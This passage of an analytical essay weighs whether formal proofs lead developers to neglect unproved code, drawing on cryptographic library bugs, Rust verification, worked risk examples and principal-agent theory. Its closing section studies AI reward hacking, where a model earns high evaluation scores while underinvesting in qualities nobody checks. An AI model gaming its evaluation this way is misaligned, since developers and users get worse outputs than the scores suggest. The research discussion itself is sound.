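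Other bugs were simple. The hpke-rs library derives each message's nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key, from a sequence number. It stored that number in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the number went back to zero and the nonces repeated. The code checked for overflow, but against $2^{96}-1$, which a 32-bit number can't reach. In part of libcrux, a single malformed message crashed the program. The verified decryption routine correctly returned an error, but the wrapper around it stopped the program on any error. The wrapper already contained a commented-out line that would have passed the error on.

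Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post by Kobeissi's company, describes these two bugs. The company infers from them that development "prioritized the verifiable core over the engineering fundamentals that surround it", which is close to a claim that effort shifted. The bugs make this more believable in one respect, because the difficulty of the code does not explain why a check that takes one line to add was missing.

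People make the same mistakes in libraries with no proofs. Symbolic Software mentions that its own implementation of Kyber, an earlier form of the ML-KEM key-exchange standard, once had the same timing flaw as the reference implementation. Cryspen's library was young, and its developers could have left the error-handling line commented out because they were busy with proofs, because they planned to return to it, or because nobody reviewed the file. The code would look the same in all three cases. Kobeissi looked only at libraries with proofs, so he cannot say how many such bugs a careful search of similar unverified libraries would find.

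The bugs are well documented. The developers' own advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of them, and the hpke-rs advisory, Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, credits him with a third. His interpretation of them needs more caution because he has a commercial interest. Symbolic Software has released hpke-ng, a direct rival to hpke-rs, and advertises that hpke-ng won 43 of 62 speed comparisons. The two companies have also quarrelled publicly about how Cryspen handled his reports. Cryspen's co-founder, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi.

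### The developer's reply

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes almost the opposite of effort shifting. According to the paper, proofs rule out whole classes of bugs and so let testers and reviewers concentrate on the unverified code. If that happens, proof work makes the rest of the job easier, and the unproved part benefits.

He supports this with HACL*, an older library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of proved source, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. They also rely on 1,800 lines of unproved C stubs, which handle differences between platforms. Over nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the stubs when they ran the code on platforms the project did not test.

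The stubs are only about 1.3% of the generated code, so bugs are far denser there than in the rest. A successful proof would produce this difference, but so would neglect of the stubs. His evidence would favour his own account if he showed that HACL*'s stubs are better than the equivalent code in unverified libraries because testers had more time for them, but he does not make that comparison.

Bhargavan also writes that he introduced one of the bugs himself, in fallback code that never ran on the modern machines he used for testing. Libcrux uses a special instruction that some ARM processors lack, and the fallback for those processors contained an error. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reported that libcrux generated different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of ARM computer. According to the advisory in GitLab's database, the error corrupted the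 library's hashes, which led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

So he did test, but not on the processors that mattered. This fits the view that unproved parts are difficult, because code for unusual hardware is hard to prove and needs that hardware to test. It also fits effort shifting, since Cryspen is a small team with a lot of proof work. Running existing tests on one more type of processor probably takes little time compared with a proof, so a shortage of attention might explain the omission better than a shortage of time.

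The proved algorithms appear to be in better shape. A developer who writes as bshastry compared five implementations of ML-KEM, including libcrux, and found no disagreement in about 181 million calls. He expected Cryspen's proofs to make bugs rarer, but argued that the test still mattered because a chain of translation tools produces the code that Signal runs. He is only one tester, but he responded to a proof by testing the part it did not cover, whereas risk compensation would have led him to test less.

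### The bugs inside the boundary

In his reply of February 12, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported three in response, all in the ML-KEM part of libcrux.

ML-KEM rounds numbers when it compresses and decompresses data. Rounding a division by $N$ correctly requires adding $N/2$ first. The specification adds 1664 in both directions, which is right for compression, where $N$ is 3329, but wrong for decompression, where $N$ is a power of two. In one case, it decompresses 0 to 832 instead of 0. The specification of encryption also omits a step that converts numbers from a transformed representation back to the ordinary one, so it adds numbers in different representations. Both errors are only in the specification, and the code that runs is correct.

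The remaining bug is in a proof. A lemma, or intermediate step, states that certain 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4095, always fit in a single bit. A proof checker would have rejected the lemma, but the project's settings made the checker accept that module without checking it, because the check was slow. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no setting or script that turned on the full check. The project's status table listed the module as fully verified, while a comment in the module's file gave its status as "Lax". The specification errors also survived because nobody had checked the proofs that would have compared the code with those specifications.

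These three bugs are better evidence of misreporting than of any weakness in proofs. Misreporting doesn't have to be deliberate, since one person may have updated the table and another the settings. But most customers see only the table, so a team credited for it has little to gain from running the slow checks. The measure then diverges from the goal, a problem a buyer can solve by running the proofs instead of reading about them. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be verified again before any change enters the repository, which is hard to reconcile with settings that skip the slow modules.

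The fourth bug that Kobeissi places inside the boundary is a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA. The proofs assume that certain Intel instructions behave in a given way, and a false assumption of that kind can make a false conclusion provable. To show how much insecure code such assumptions can let through, Kobeissi built five insecure programs that compile, pass their tests and translate into Cryspen's proof language without a warning (*Verification Facade*, 2026). They demonstrate what a careless or dishonest developer could do and are not bugs he found in use. By April 2026 his company had counted 16 real vulnerabilities across six projects (Symbolic Software, *The Verification Facade*, 2026).

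Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's work with Amazon's verified cryptographic code. He found the same types of failure at the boundary in both, but the projects differed greatly in how they document the boundary, whether they run the proofs automatically and how clearly they explain what the proofs cover. This suggests that misreporting depends more on management than on the method. The comparison is weaker evidence about neglect because both projects have proofs, and a test for neglect would need to include a project without them.

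In *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, Amazon engineers Kostic and Chapman (2026) explain that they prove full functional correctness only for the assembly code. For the C code, they prove memory and type safety, meaning that it does not misuse memory or confuse kinds of data. The security company AISLE has found vulnerabilities in Amazon's wider library, AWS-LC. One function that checks messages with several signers validated the certificate chain of only the last signer. AISLE describes the other vulnerabilities as much like those it had found in OpenSSL, the standard example of a library built mainly without proofs. If the faulty code lies outside Amazon's proofs, as seems likely for certificate handling, this is some evidence that unproved code in a partly verified library has the same kinds of flaws as code in a library built mainly without proofs. AISLE did not measure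 whether it fails more often.

### Isolated proofs and difficulty that moves

Developers of zero-knowledge systems face a similar boundary. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic message that shows a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The software that produces and checks these messages can have bugs, so developers have begun to write machine-checked proofs about it.

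*ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this work, focusing on zero-knowledge virtual machines, which can produce such a message for any ordinary program. The review found that none of these machines has a proof that covers the whole machine. The best-covered part is the set of equations that describe a correct run of each instruction. The component that runs the program and records its steps is largely unverified, as are the parts that tie instructions together and the code that makes the final check.

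They also found that developers often move complexity between components without removing it. Many recent designs replace elaborate equations with a lookup, which checks that a value appears in a table of correct ones. This makes the equations simpler and easier to prove, but the system is then only as reliable as the lookup mechanism and its tables. The proofs for one such system, OpenVM, assume that the mechanism linking its parts is sound.

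The engineers could spend as many hours on the lookup code as they would have without a proof, and it could still have more bugs because the job has become harder. Time records would not show this cause. Unlike with effort shifting, nobody works less, but the result for the user is the same. However, designers adopted lookups largely for simplicity, so the proof may have little to do with that choice.

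Kolozyan and colleagues note that outside contractors often do the verification. When they do, the proofs take no time from the developers' own engineers, although the fee may come out of the same budget as testing. The paper also cites several proofs of versions that the developers have since replaced, so those certificates apply to software that should no longer be in use.

A survey of 48 practitioners allows a rough test of the idea that the uncovered parts are the hardest. Respondents said which kinds of bug are hard to detect by hand and which kinds current tools cover adequately.

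| Kind of bug | Hard to detect by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Equations that accept invalid runs | 72% | 70% |
| Flaws in the proof system | 60% | 15% |
| Mismatch between intended and actual meaning | 53% | 30% |
| Arithmetic errors | 44% | 78% |
| Errors in generating the verifier's random challenges | 44% | 25% |
| Misuse of cryptographic building blocks | 33% | 12% |
| Errors in connecting the system to others | 26% | 5% |

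Difficulty alone does not explain which bugs the tools leave out. If it did, coverage would fall as difficulty rises, but across the seven kinds of bug the correlation between the two is about +0.5. The kind that the most respondents call hard to detect is among the best covered, and the kind that the fewest call hard is the least covered. Flaws in the proof system do fit the explanation, since 60% of respondents call them hard to detect and 15% call them covered. This evidence is limited, because seven data points are very few, the tools include AI models and bug-finders as well as proofs, and a bug that is easy to spot by hand might still be hard to rule out by proof.

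Most of the practitioners still reviewed code by hand (79% of the developers and 83% of the auditors), and about half of the developers relied on test suites. Without figures from before the proofs, we cannot tell whether they check less than they used to.

### Proofs about code that people had already tested

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports a campaign that started instead with mature code. Rust is a programming language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, but its standard library contains about 7,500 functions marked "unsafe", for which the programmer has to guarantee safety. Since November 2024 the Rust Foundation has offered cash rewards for proofs about specific parts of the library, through 29 published challenges. Contributors also built a tool that generates proof attempts automatically. By March 2026 it had verified 11,970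 of the library's roughly 34,000 functions against the kinds of memory error it can check.

The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the library's existing testing, especially with Miri, a tool that checks running code for forbidden operations. They argue that the proofs are still valuable because they cover all inputs, not just those tested.

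The null result limits how much of the pattern elsewhere can be explained by the removal of bugs. If years of testing have already removed nearly all the memory errors from a piece of code, a proof can remove few more, so it cannot much change where the remaining bugs lie. In a mature library, a heavy concentration of memory bugs just outside the proof's boundary would therefore need another explanation. libcrux was a young library, with version numbers still below 0.1, so its proofs may have removed many more memory errors.

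The campaign also offers the best evidence that proofs stop where the work becomes hardest. Two of the challenges concern code that many threads use at once, and nobody had submitted an acceptable solution to either, despite the prizes on offer. Proving such code requires a formal account of the order in which threads see each other's changes. Generic functions, which work with many types of data, account for 9,635 of the 17,207 functions that the automatic tool skipped. About 85% of the functions that it verified were not marked unsafe and contained no unsafe code. A reader who sees only the total number of verified functions could overestimate how much of the dangerous code the proofs cover.

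Most of the people who wrote the proofs did not maintain the library. They worked in a separate copy, which they periodically updated from the original, so the rewards for proofs gave the maintainers little reason to test less. Cook and colleagues also report side benefits from the proof work. Contributors added missing safety labels, corrected wrong comments, and found that some processor-specific operations gave wrong results. They found those wrong results through random testing that one challenge had paid for, so the rewards funded some testing as well as proofs.

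### How far the cases separate the explanations

Only the CompCert tests had a proper comparison, and they support the explanation that proof removes bugs from the code it covers. Libcrux provides direct evidence of misreporting, which anyone can check by running the project's proofs with the slow modules switched on. The difficulty of the unproved parts explains the gaps in Rust's standard library quite well, but it doesn't explain a missing one-line check in a wrapper. It is plausible that users misread the scope of a proof when developers call a library verified without saying which parts, but none of these studies followed what users did with that description.

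Nobody in these cases measured effort on the unproved part before and after a proof, so the cases neither confirm nor rule out effort shifting or risk compensation. Where the bugs lie should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of either. The effort that proofs take is a better reason to take effort shifting seriously. This reason applies most to small teams that write both the proofs and the wrappers, as Cryspen does, and least where outsiders do the proofs, as in the Rust campaign.

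Cryspen's repository may be a good place to test whether proof work draws care away from the code around it. Bhargavan writes that each addition must document its verification status, and libcrux still contains modules without proofs. A researcher could date the start of proof work on each module, then compare the tests, review comments and supported platforms for its wrapper with those for wrappers around modules that had no proof yet. The same team wrote both in the same months, so differences in skill or deadlines would matter less. Cryspen did not choose at random which modules to prove, and it may have started with the most important ones, whose wrappers would get more attention anyway. That would hide some of the shift in effort, so any fall in care that still appeared would be hard to explain away.

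## The argument that proofs lead to neglect of an AI system's unproved parts

Bug reports do not reveal whether a proof drew care away from the code around it, so the worry about AI systems depends mostly on an argument from incentives. It has four premises:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends on matters the proof does not cover, such as the accuracy of the world model, the sensors, the people around the system, and effects through variables that the model omits.
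2. Customers, regulators and investors attach their rewards to the certificate.
3. Work on the proved and unproved parts draws on the same people, time and attention.
4. Liability, reputation and unrewarded care do not hold up effort on the unproved parts.

The conclusion is that the developer will take less care over the unproved parts than it would have without the proof. Care would fall because of rewards, shared time and weak liability, and the fall would matter because the proof's coverage has gaps. All four premises are matters of degree. Even if the conclusion holds, the system may not become more dangerous, because the proof removes some risk too.

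No published study appears to have measured whether AI developers shift effort in this way, so the evidence on each premise is indirect. Much of it comes from people who were arguing about something else.

### Premise 1: harm depends on what the proof leaves out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates this premise with the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used PropCheck, a verification tool, to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the physical process of landing, or about a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so a perfect proof about the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

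Even a proof that describes the surroundings can be wrong about them. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), software inferred the rules of puzzle games and produced machine-checked proofs that a level was impossible below a certain budget. Two of the proved budgets were too high because the inferred rules were wrong. The model of one level needed revision because a block collects fuel over a wider area when it grows than when it walks. The proof checker could not have detected these errors because the proofs followed correctly from their premises.

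Dickson adds that a buyer has no simple way to tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Advocates accept this, and ARIA lists it among its open problems, noting that a regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), a proof guarantees the safety of a deployed system only under four conditions, including a sound checker and an adequate link between the proved model and that system.

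Dickson's critics objected mainly to his choice of target. One reader replied that his post answered the most extreme claims for provable safety fairly well but wrongly treated the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as equivalent to them. Dickson had argued, for example, that a proof about synthetic DNA would require years-long simulations of entire human bodies. The reader answered that the proposal was to check only whether someone is using a DNA synthesiser to make something harmful.

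A narrower claim is easier to prove, but narrowing the claim can leave harms outside the proof. A synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a list may still make one that nobody has listed. Compiling the list then becomes the most important job, and a proof checker cannot verify that it was done well.

Proofs that cover only part of a system can still be very valuable. ARIA points to HACMS, an American defence research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The programme dealt with one way of causing harm, breaking in through the software, and nobody had proved that the helicopter would not crash.

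For AI systems the unproved share is likely to be larger. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools. If he is right, a proof about a product built on a large language model would have to cover the software around the model and leave the model itself unproved. The neural networks that Giraud and colleagues verified for grid dispatch are an exception because they do one narrow calculation.

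The premise is hardest to answer when the world model omits a variable. Suppose the grid controller finds it cheapest to call on the same few gas plants every cold evening. Each command stays within the proved limits, but pressure in the gas pipeline falls and the plants shut down. The world model has no variable for gas pressure, so the controller uses the pipeline heavily without accounting for the drop, and a longer proof about the same model would not prevent the shutdown.

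Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe four gaps between what people want from software and how it behaves in use. Verifying a program against its specification closes the gap between them, but it cannot close the gap between what people want and what the specification requires, or the gap between the assumed environment and the real one. Sion and April leave the last two gaps to human approval and to evidence from the running system. The premise that a proof leaves some risks uncovered is therefore true of nearly every system, and it is more useful to ask how much of the total risk lies outside the proof.

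### Premise 2: rewards attach to the certificate

A grid company buys a controller to get cheap dispatch and few blackouts, not for the sake of its proof. It could pay the developer directly for those two results. But dispatch costs appear in its accounts every month, while blackouts are too rare for the company to learn much from them about the developer's care. Paying for cheap dispatch gives the developer a second measured task, which takes time away from work on the sensors, just as the proof does.

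Proofs also have benefits unrelated to certificates. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes proofs about a trading platform at the company Bullish. The work exposed four real bugs, one of which inflated a funding charge by a factor of $10^{12}$. Finding an error like that pays for itself. A company that wants proofs for this reason will direct them to the code where it expects errors to lose it money, rather than to whatever a certificate requires.

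Funders can also reward the search for failures. ARIA's call for proposals that closed on July 1, 2026 had two tracks, one for building and verifying security-critical components and one for adversarial evaluation.

The premise is fairly weak for AI at present, because few developers can earn much from a certificate. The laws in California and Illinois reward audits only modestly, and neither requires a mathematical proof. The premise would be much stronger if grid operators or regulators made a proof a condition of entry. The argument about neglect is therefore largely a forecast of what would happen under a rule like ARIA's original gatekeeper plan.

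### Premise 3: the same people, time and attention

A team that writes a proof must state its assumptions, which may lead it to examine things it would otherwise have taken for granted. If so, proof work and care for the unproved parts are complements in effort, and the argument fails.

The best recent example is a proof about an operating-system kernel, the program that manages memory, files and hardware for other programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, running on a detailed model of a RISC-V processor, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Their theorems depend on that processor model, which they took from RISC-V International and extended with a model of memory and devices.

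Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not complete one of their proofs about page tables, which record the memory each program may use. The fault was in the processor model, where one processor core could accidentally restore an entry that another core had just deleted. The model's developers agreed that this was a real error. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran short test programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and proved that the model allowed every result they observed. Their proof project therefore improved one of its own trusted parts and led them to test others.

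They found the error because it made the model behave worse than it should have, and no proof could succeed until it was fixed. An error that made the model behave better than it should would not have stopped the proof. If the grid team's world model assumes that sensors are always accurate, for example, the proof becomes easier, and nothing in the proof work will prompt anyone to question the assumption. The puzzle-game proofs failed like this because they left out a way to collect fuel. Proof work is good at exposing assumptions that are too pessimistic, but finding ones that are too optimistic requires comparing the model with the real system.

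Such comparisons can be uneven. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their disk model only against the emulator, because the board and the simulated processor had no disk of that type. But once an assumption is explicit, it is often easy to see where a correction belongs. When the puzzle-game proofs turned out to be wrong, the repairs changed specific premises, and the software then produced new proofs.

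Building a model can also lead people to learn about the world. HASH, a start-up in ARIA's programme, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The grid team might learn as much by interviewing control-room staff. Whether it does the interviews depends on how much the customer cares about the model, because a proof can succeed even when the model is poor.

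Written assumptions can also go unread. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a theorem about recovery after a crash that assumed the computer started with a fresh copy of the disk at every reboot, so it proved nothing about recovering the data that was on the disk before the crash. The AI agents had recorded the problem in a project document, but it was one item in a long list of mostly irrelevant details, and the researchers had not read the whole document. They found out when they asked the agents to archive finished projects and learned that this one was unfinished. The final theorem does cover files that survive a reboot.

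Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not. This is the closest either side of the debate comes to the economists' concern. His point is strongest for harms that nobody knows how to put into equations. But for a power grid, where engineers have good equations for most of what matters, a formal model may be one of the better ways to find out what could go wrong.

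The premise is therefore most plausible when proof work tightens bounds on a fixed model and least plausible when it improves the model.

### Premise 4: nothing else holds up effort

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes software bugs as partly a negative externality, a cost that falls on users rather than the developer, and gives this as one reason why few companies have paid for proofs. It is equally a reason for companies to neglect their sensors, so the proved and unproved parts may both have received too little care before any certificate existed.

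Developers do bear some of the losses from accidents, however. Suppose that a blackout costs £50 million, and that finishing a proof would take enough time away from work on the sensors to raise the annual risk of a blackout from 4% to 5%. A developer that pays for all the damage then expects to lose another £500,000 a year, so it will seek the certificate only if it is worth more than that. If the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, it will seek any certificate worth more than £50,000 a year.

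Liability discourages a developer from sacrificing safety for a certificate, but a large enough reward can outweigh the liability. Market access for a grid controller could easily be worth millions.

Reputation is a weaker restraint because accidents are rare. A controller with a 4% annual risk of a blackout has a 66% chance of running for ten years without one, and a controller with a 5% risk has a 60% chance. A customer could watch one controller for a decade and have almost no idea which kind it had bought. A developer with hundreds of installations would have a more informative record, and so would its customers if they shared their data, but investigators would still have to trace the failures to their causes.

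Professional pride makes a team start with more care, but in the worked example a reward still displaces just as much of it. The premise is therefore too strong. Liability, reputation and pride all keep effort above zero, and liability also deters some bad bargains, but none of them ensures that effort on the unproved parts will not fall.

Effort should not always stay on the unproved parts. A developer that had to pay for all the damage from a blackout might still move days of work from the sensors to a proof, if the proof lowered the total risk of one.

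### When neglect does harm

The grid team in the earlier example has 100 engineer-days to divide between two parts of the controller's risk. The first is the risk that the controller issues commands outside its limits, which a proof can remove. The second covers everything else, including the grid model, the sensors and the operator's screen. Suppose that $e$ days of work on either part leave an annual failure risk of $100/e$ percent, so doubling the days halves the risk.

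Without a proof, the best plan is to spend fifty days on each part, which leaves a 2% risk in each, or about 4% in total. A proof removes the risk in the first part but uses days that could have gone to the second.

| Plan | Days left for the unproved part | Risk in the first part | Risk in the unproved part | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 50 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Proof costing 70 days | 30 | 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
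| Proof costing 75 days | 25 | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| Proof costing 80 days | 20 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

The 70-day proof makes the controller safer, even though every step of the argument about neglect can be correct. The team takes 20 days away from the sensors, the model and the screen, and the risk there rises by two thirds. An auditor who looked only at those parts would rightly report that they had become worse, but the total risk falls from 4% to 3.3%. The break-even point is 75 days, so the 80-day proof, which involves the same kind of neglect, leaves the controller more dangerous.

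The figures are invented, and the answer depends on several of them, most of all on the share of the risk that the proof can remove. Suppose that share is a fifth, as with software on the Mars missions, and that a team without a proof would spend 20 days on the part the proof would cover and 80 on the rest, leaving risks of 0.8% and 3.2%. The total is still 4%, and doubling the days on either part still halves its risk. The break-even point then drops from 75 days to 36, and a 70-day proof would raise the total to about 8.5%. Dickson's point about coverage therefore implies, though he does not say so, that the less of the risk a proof covers, the less time it can take and still be worth the other work it displaces.

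An imperfect proof also has to take less work to be worthwhile. If a mistake in the specification leaves a 0.5% risk in the first part, the break-even point in the original example falls from 75 to about 71 days.

Proof work can offset this effect when it also helps check the unproved part. If 20 of the 70 days spent on the proof also help check the grid model and the sensor records, the unproved part gets the equivalent of 50 days, as it did before. Its risk stays at 2%, and so does the total. By choosing such proof work, a team can remove the first risk without raising the second.

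Neglect by people other than the engineers can undo the gain. Suppose that the grid company's own trials of the controller catch half of all faults before it goes live. With the trials, the risk is 2% without a proof and 1.7% with the 70-day proof. If the company trusts the proof and drops the trials, the risk rises to 3.3%. The engineers made a good decision, but the public is worse off than if nobody had proved anything. In this example, the grid company's response to the certificate matters more than how the engineers divide their time.

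### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about software have taken years of work. Kleppmann puts the verification of seL4 at 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line of code. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) gives 22 person-years for seL4 and six for the proofs about the CompCert compiler.

AI agents have made some proofs much cheaper or faster to produce. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the 6,657 lines of the xv6 kernel in 102 days, including the time to build their method, and their AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or some 240 lines for each line of the kernel. Nobody has to read it, because a proof checker accepts or rejects it. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent turned two written proofs, one by people and one by an AI, into machine-checked versions of about 2,000 lines each, for about $140 each. Falda reports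 that agents proved 26 statements his team had been assuming without proof, in 17 hours of work. He estimates that this was about 60 times faster per statement than an earlier method, although the figures for that method come from his own team.

For a controller that the developer retrains every few months, maintaining the proofs matters as much as writing them. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed and recompiled the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Upkeep is more expensive according to *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), since verifying a single function can cost tens or even hundreds of dollars and a developer would have to pay again after every edit. Its researchers thought companies were unlikely to accept that cost, though model prices and abilities have changed since.

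These results apply only partly to the grid controller. They concern ordinary software, where a person or an agent has to construct the proof. For small neural networks, tools such as αβ-CROWN compute the proof automatically, so people spend much of their effort choosing the limits, modelling the grid and designing a network that the tool can handle. xv6 is also a small kernel, and the theorems proved about it do not rule out leaks of information from one process to another.

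Suppose nonetheless that the grid team's proof now takes 20 days. If the other 80 days go to the unproved part, its risk is 1.25%, and so is the total. That is far below the 4% without a proof, and below any risk the team could reach with a time-consuming proof. Here the unproved part gets more care than it would have if nobody had asked for a certificate.

The benefit of a faster proof disappears if the customer or the developer's managers cut the saved time from the budget. A 20-day proof saves 50 days compared with the 70-day proof. With a budget of 50 days, the unproved part gets 30 days and the total risk is 3.3%, the same as with the 70-day proof. With a budget of 40 days, the unproved part gets 20 days and the total risk is 5%, which is worse than 100 days of work without any proof. The proof is still worth having at that budget, since 40 days of work without it would leave a risk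 of 10%. The smaller budget causes the harm, and the proof contributes only if somebody cut the budget because the proof made the controller seem safe.

Customers might also ask for more proofs if each one takes less time. Four 20-day proofs take 80 days, leaving as little time for the unproved parts as a single 80-day proof. The extra proofs are worth doing only if they remove enough risk from what would otherwise be unproved.

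When proofs take little effort to produce, people's remaining work changes. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to writing the specification, which he thinks is still far easier than writing the proof by hand. In the Isabelle study, the reviewers concentrated on whether the machine's definitions and theorem statements matched the written originals, because the checker verified the proofs. The version based on the AI's written proof needed more rounds of review. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their agents poor at inventing suitable abstractions, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper.

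This fits Dickson's 2024 forecast that AI would help with proving much sooner than with modelling and specification. He also expected major help with serious AI threats to arrive only with superintelligence, a forecast that is harder to judge. The puzzle-game software inferred usable rules by itself and repaired them when they were wrong, but a puzzle game is much simpler than a power grid.

Developers may also use AI to check specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that fix software and prove the fix correct, used a panel of language models to audit its specifications and describes the panel's verdicts as evidence, not proof. Falda's method relies on more trusted components than earlier verified systems did. It sometimes replaces a statement with a theorem from a different proof system, and a person has to vouch that the two mean the same thing. Making proofs easier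 to produce can thus increase how much people take on trust, even while more of the code has a proof.

ARIA hopes that better tools will let a small human team steer and audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. In the grid example, a company that gives the proofs to agents and keeps its engineers has 80 days for the sensors, the model and the screen. If it keeps only enough engineers to audit the specification, it may have a better proof than any of its rivals but no one to find out which sensors drift in cold weather.

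## When the AI system is the agent

So far the agent has been a person or an organisation, and the AI system has been the product. Several researchers have applied the theory to training, with the developer as the principal and the model as the agent. A developer who trains a model to write software can check automatically whether its programs pass a set of tests, but checking whether they are secure and readable is much harder. If training rewards only passing the tests, security and readability may suffer, much as sensor work may suffer when a customer pays for a proof.

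### What effort and reward mean for a model

A model's effort is computation, such as the reasoning it generates before it answers or the files it opens. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) treats costly queries for information as effort, in a game where the answers mainly help the next model in a team. The theory applies as long as computation is limited, even if it isn't unpleasant for the model.

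The reward is an evaluation score or a passed check. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is closer to selective breeding than to a salary, because the model does not receive the score as compensation.

When the agent is an AI system, the developer owes it no risk premium, so displacement is the only reason left in equation (7) to keep a reward weak. Displacement also persists in a trained model after the scoring stops, whereas an engineer can go back to the sensors once the proof is finished. But the developer can test the same model before and after training, on any quality and as often as it likes, which the grid company cannot do with its engineers.

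A prompt can also specify the reward. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models a designer who limits the computation and describes the goal in a prompt that can mention only broad features of the output. The designer then cannot get some outputs, however they word the prompt. Combining the outputs of several copies of the AI system, each given a different prompt, can make some of these possible.

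### Effective weights and a fixed budget

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is the closest translation of Holmström and Milgrom's theory to AI systems. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. In the paper's model, an output has $N$ qualities, and the evaluation covers only the first $K$. The AI system divides a fixed budget $B$ of computation among the qualities. Effort $e_i$ produces an amount $g_i(e_i)$ of quality $i$, with diminishing returns, and the developer values the output at $\sum w_i g_i(e_i)$, where $w_i$ is the true weight of quality $i$.

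The system behaves as if it maximised the same sum with different weights:

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the weight that the evaluation gives to quality $i$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real aims. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. The term $(1-\lambda)w_i$ corresponds to unrewarded care.

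Their main result, Proposition 1, is that under any training method the system puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities, and the output is worth less to the developer than it could be.

The proof uses the distortion index, $D_i = \tilde w_i/w_i$, which is the ratio of effective to true weight. It is $1-\lambda$ for every unevaluated quality and higher for every evaluated one, because $r_i$ is positive. At the system's optimum, moving a little effort from one quality to another gains nothing, so $\tilde w_i g_i'(e_i)$ is the same for all qualities. An unevaluated quality therefore cannot receive more than its best share. If it did, every other quality would also have to receive more than its best share, because its index is at least as high, and the total would exceed the budget.

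To see the size of the effect, suppose there are three equally important qualities, with $g(e) = \sqrt e$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. With this $g$, each quality's share of the budget is proportional to the square of its effective weight.

| Quality | True weight | Evaluation weight | Distortion index | Share of budget | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 13% | 33% |
| Second | 1 | 5 | 3 | 84% | 33% |
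| Third | 1 | not evaluated | 0.5 | 2% | 33% |

The proposition is correct as long as every quality receives some effort. If the best plan already gives some qualities nothing, the system's plan can coincide with it. But the result depends on Wang and Huang's assumption that the unevaluated qualities have the lowest relative weight. In their model, the system's tendencies apart from the evaluation are the developer's own priorities, scaled down evenly. A real model gets these tendencies from its training text and earlier rounds of training, and they need not match what the developer wants. Suppose earlier training left the model inclined to add long caveats, so that the third quality has an inherited weight of 5 instead of 1. Its effective weight is then 2.5, and it receives 37% of the budget, more than its best share, although nobody evaluates it.

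The same assumption makes evaluation look purely harmful. With no evaluation, every index equals $1-\lambda$, and the system divides its budget perfectly. In the example, the output is worth 83% of the best possible value when the evaluation covers two qualities, 91% when it covers only the first, and 100% when it covers none. If this were the whole effect, developers would have no reason to score AI systems. In practice they score them because training makes the systems better at the task, but in this model neither the budget nor the productivity of effort can rise.

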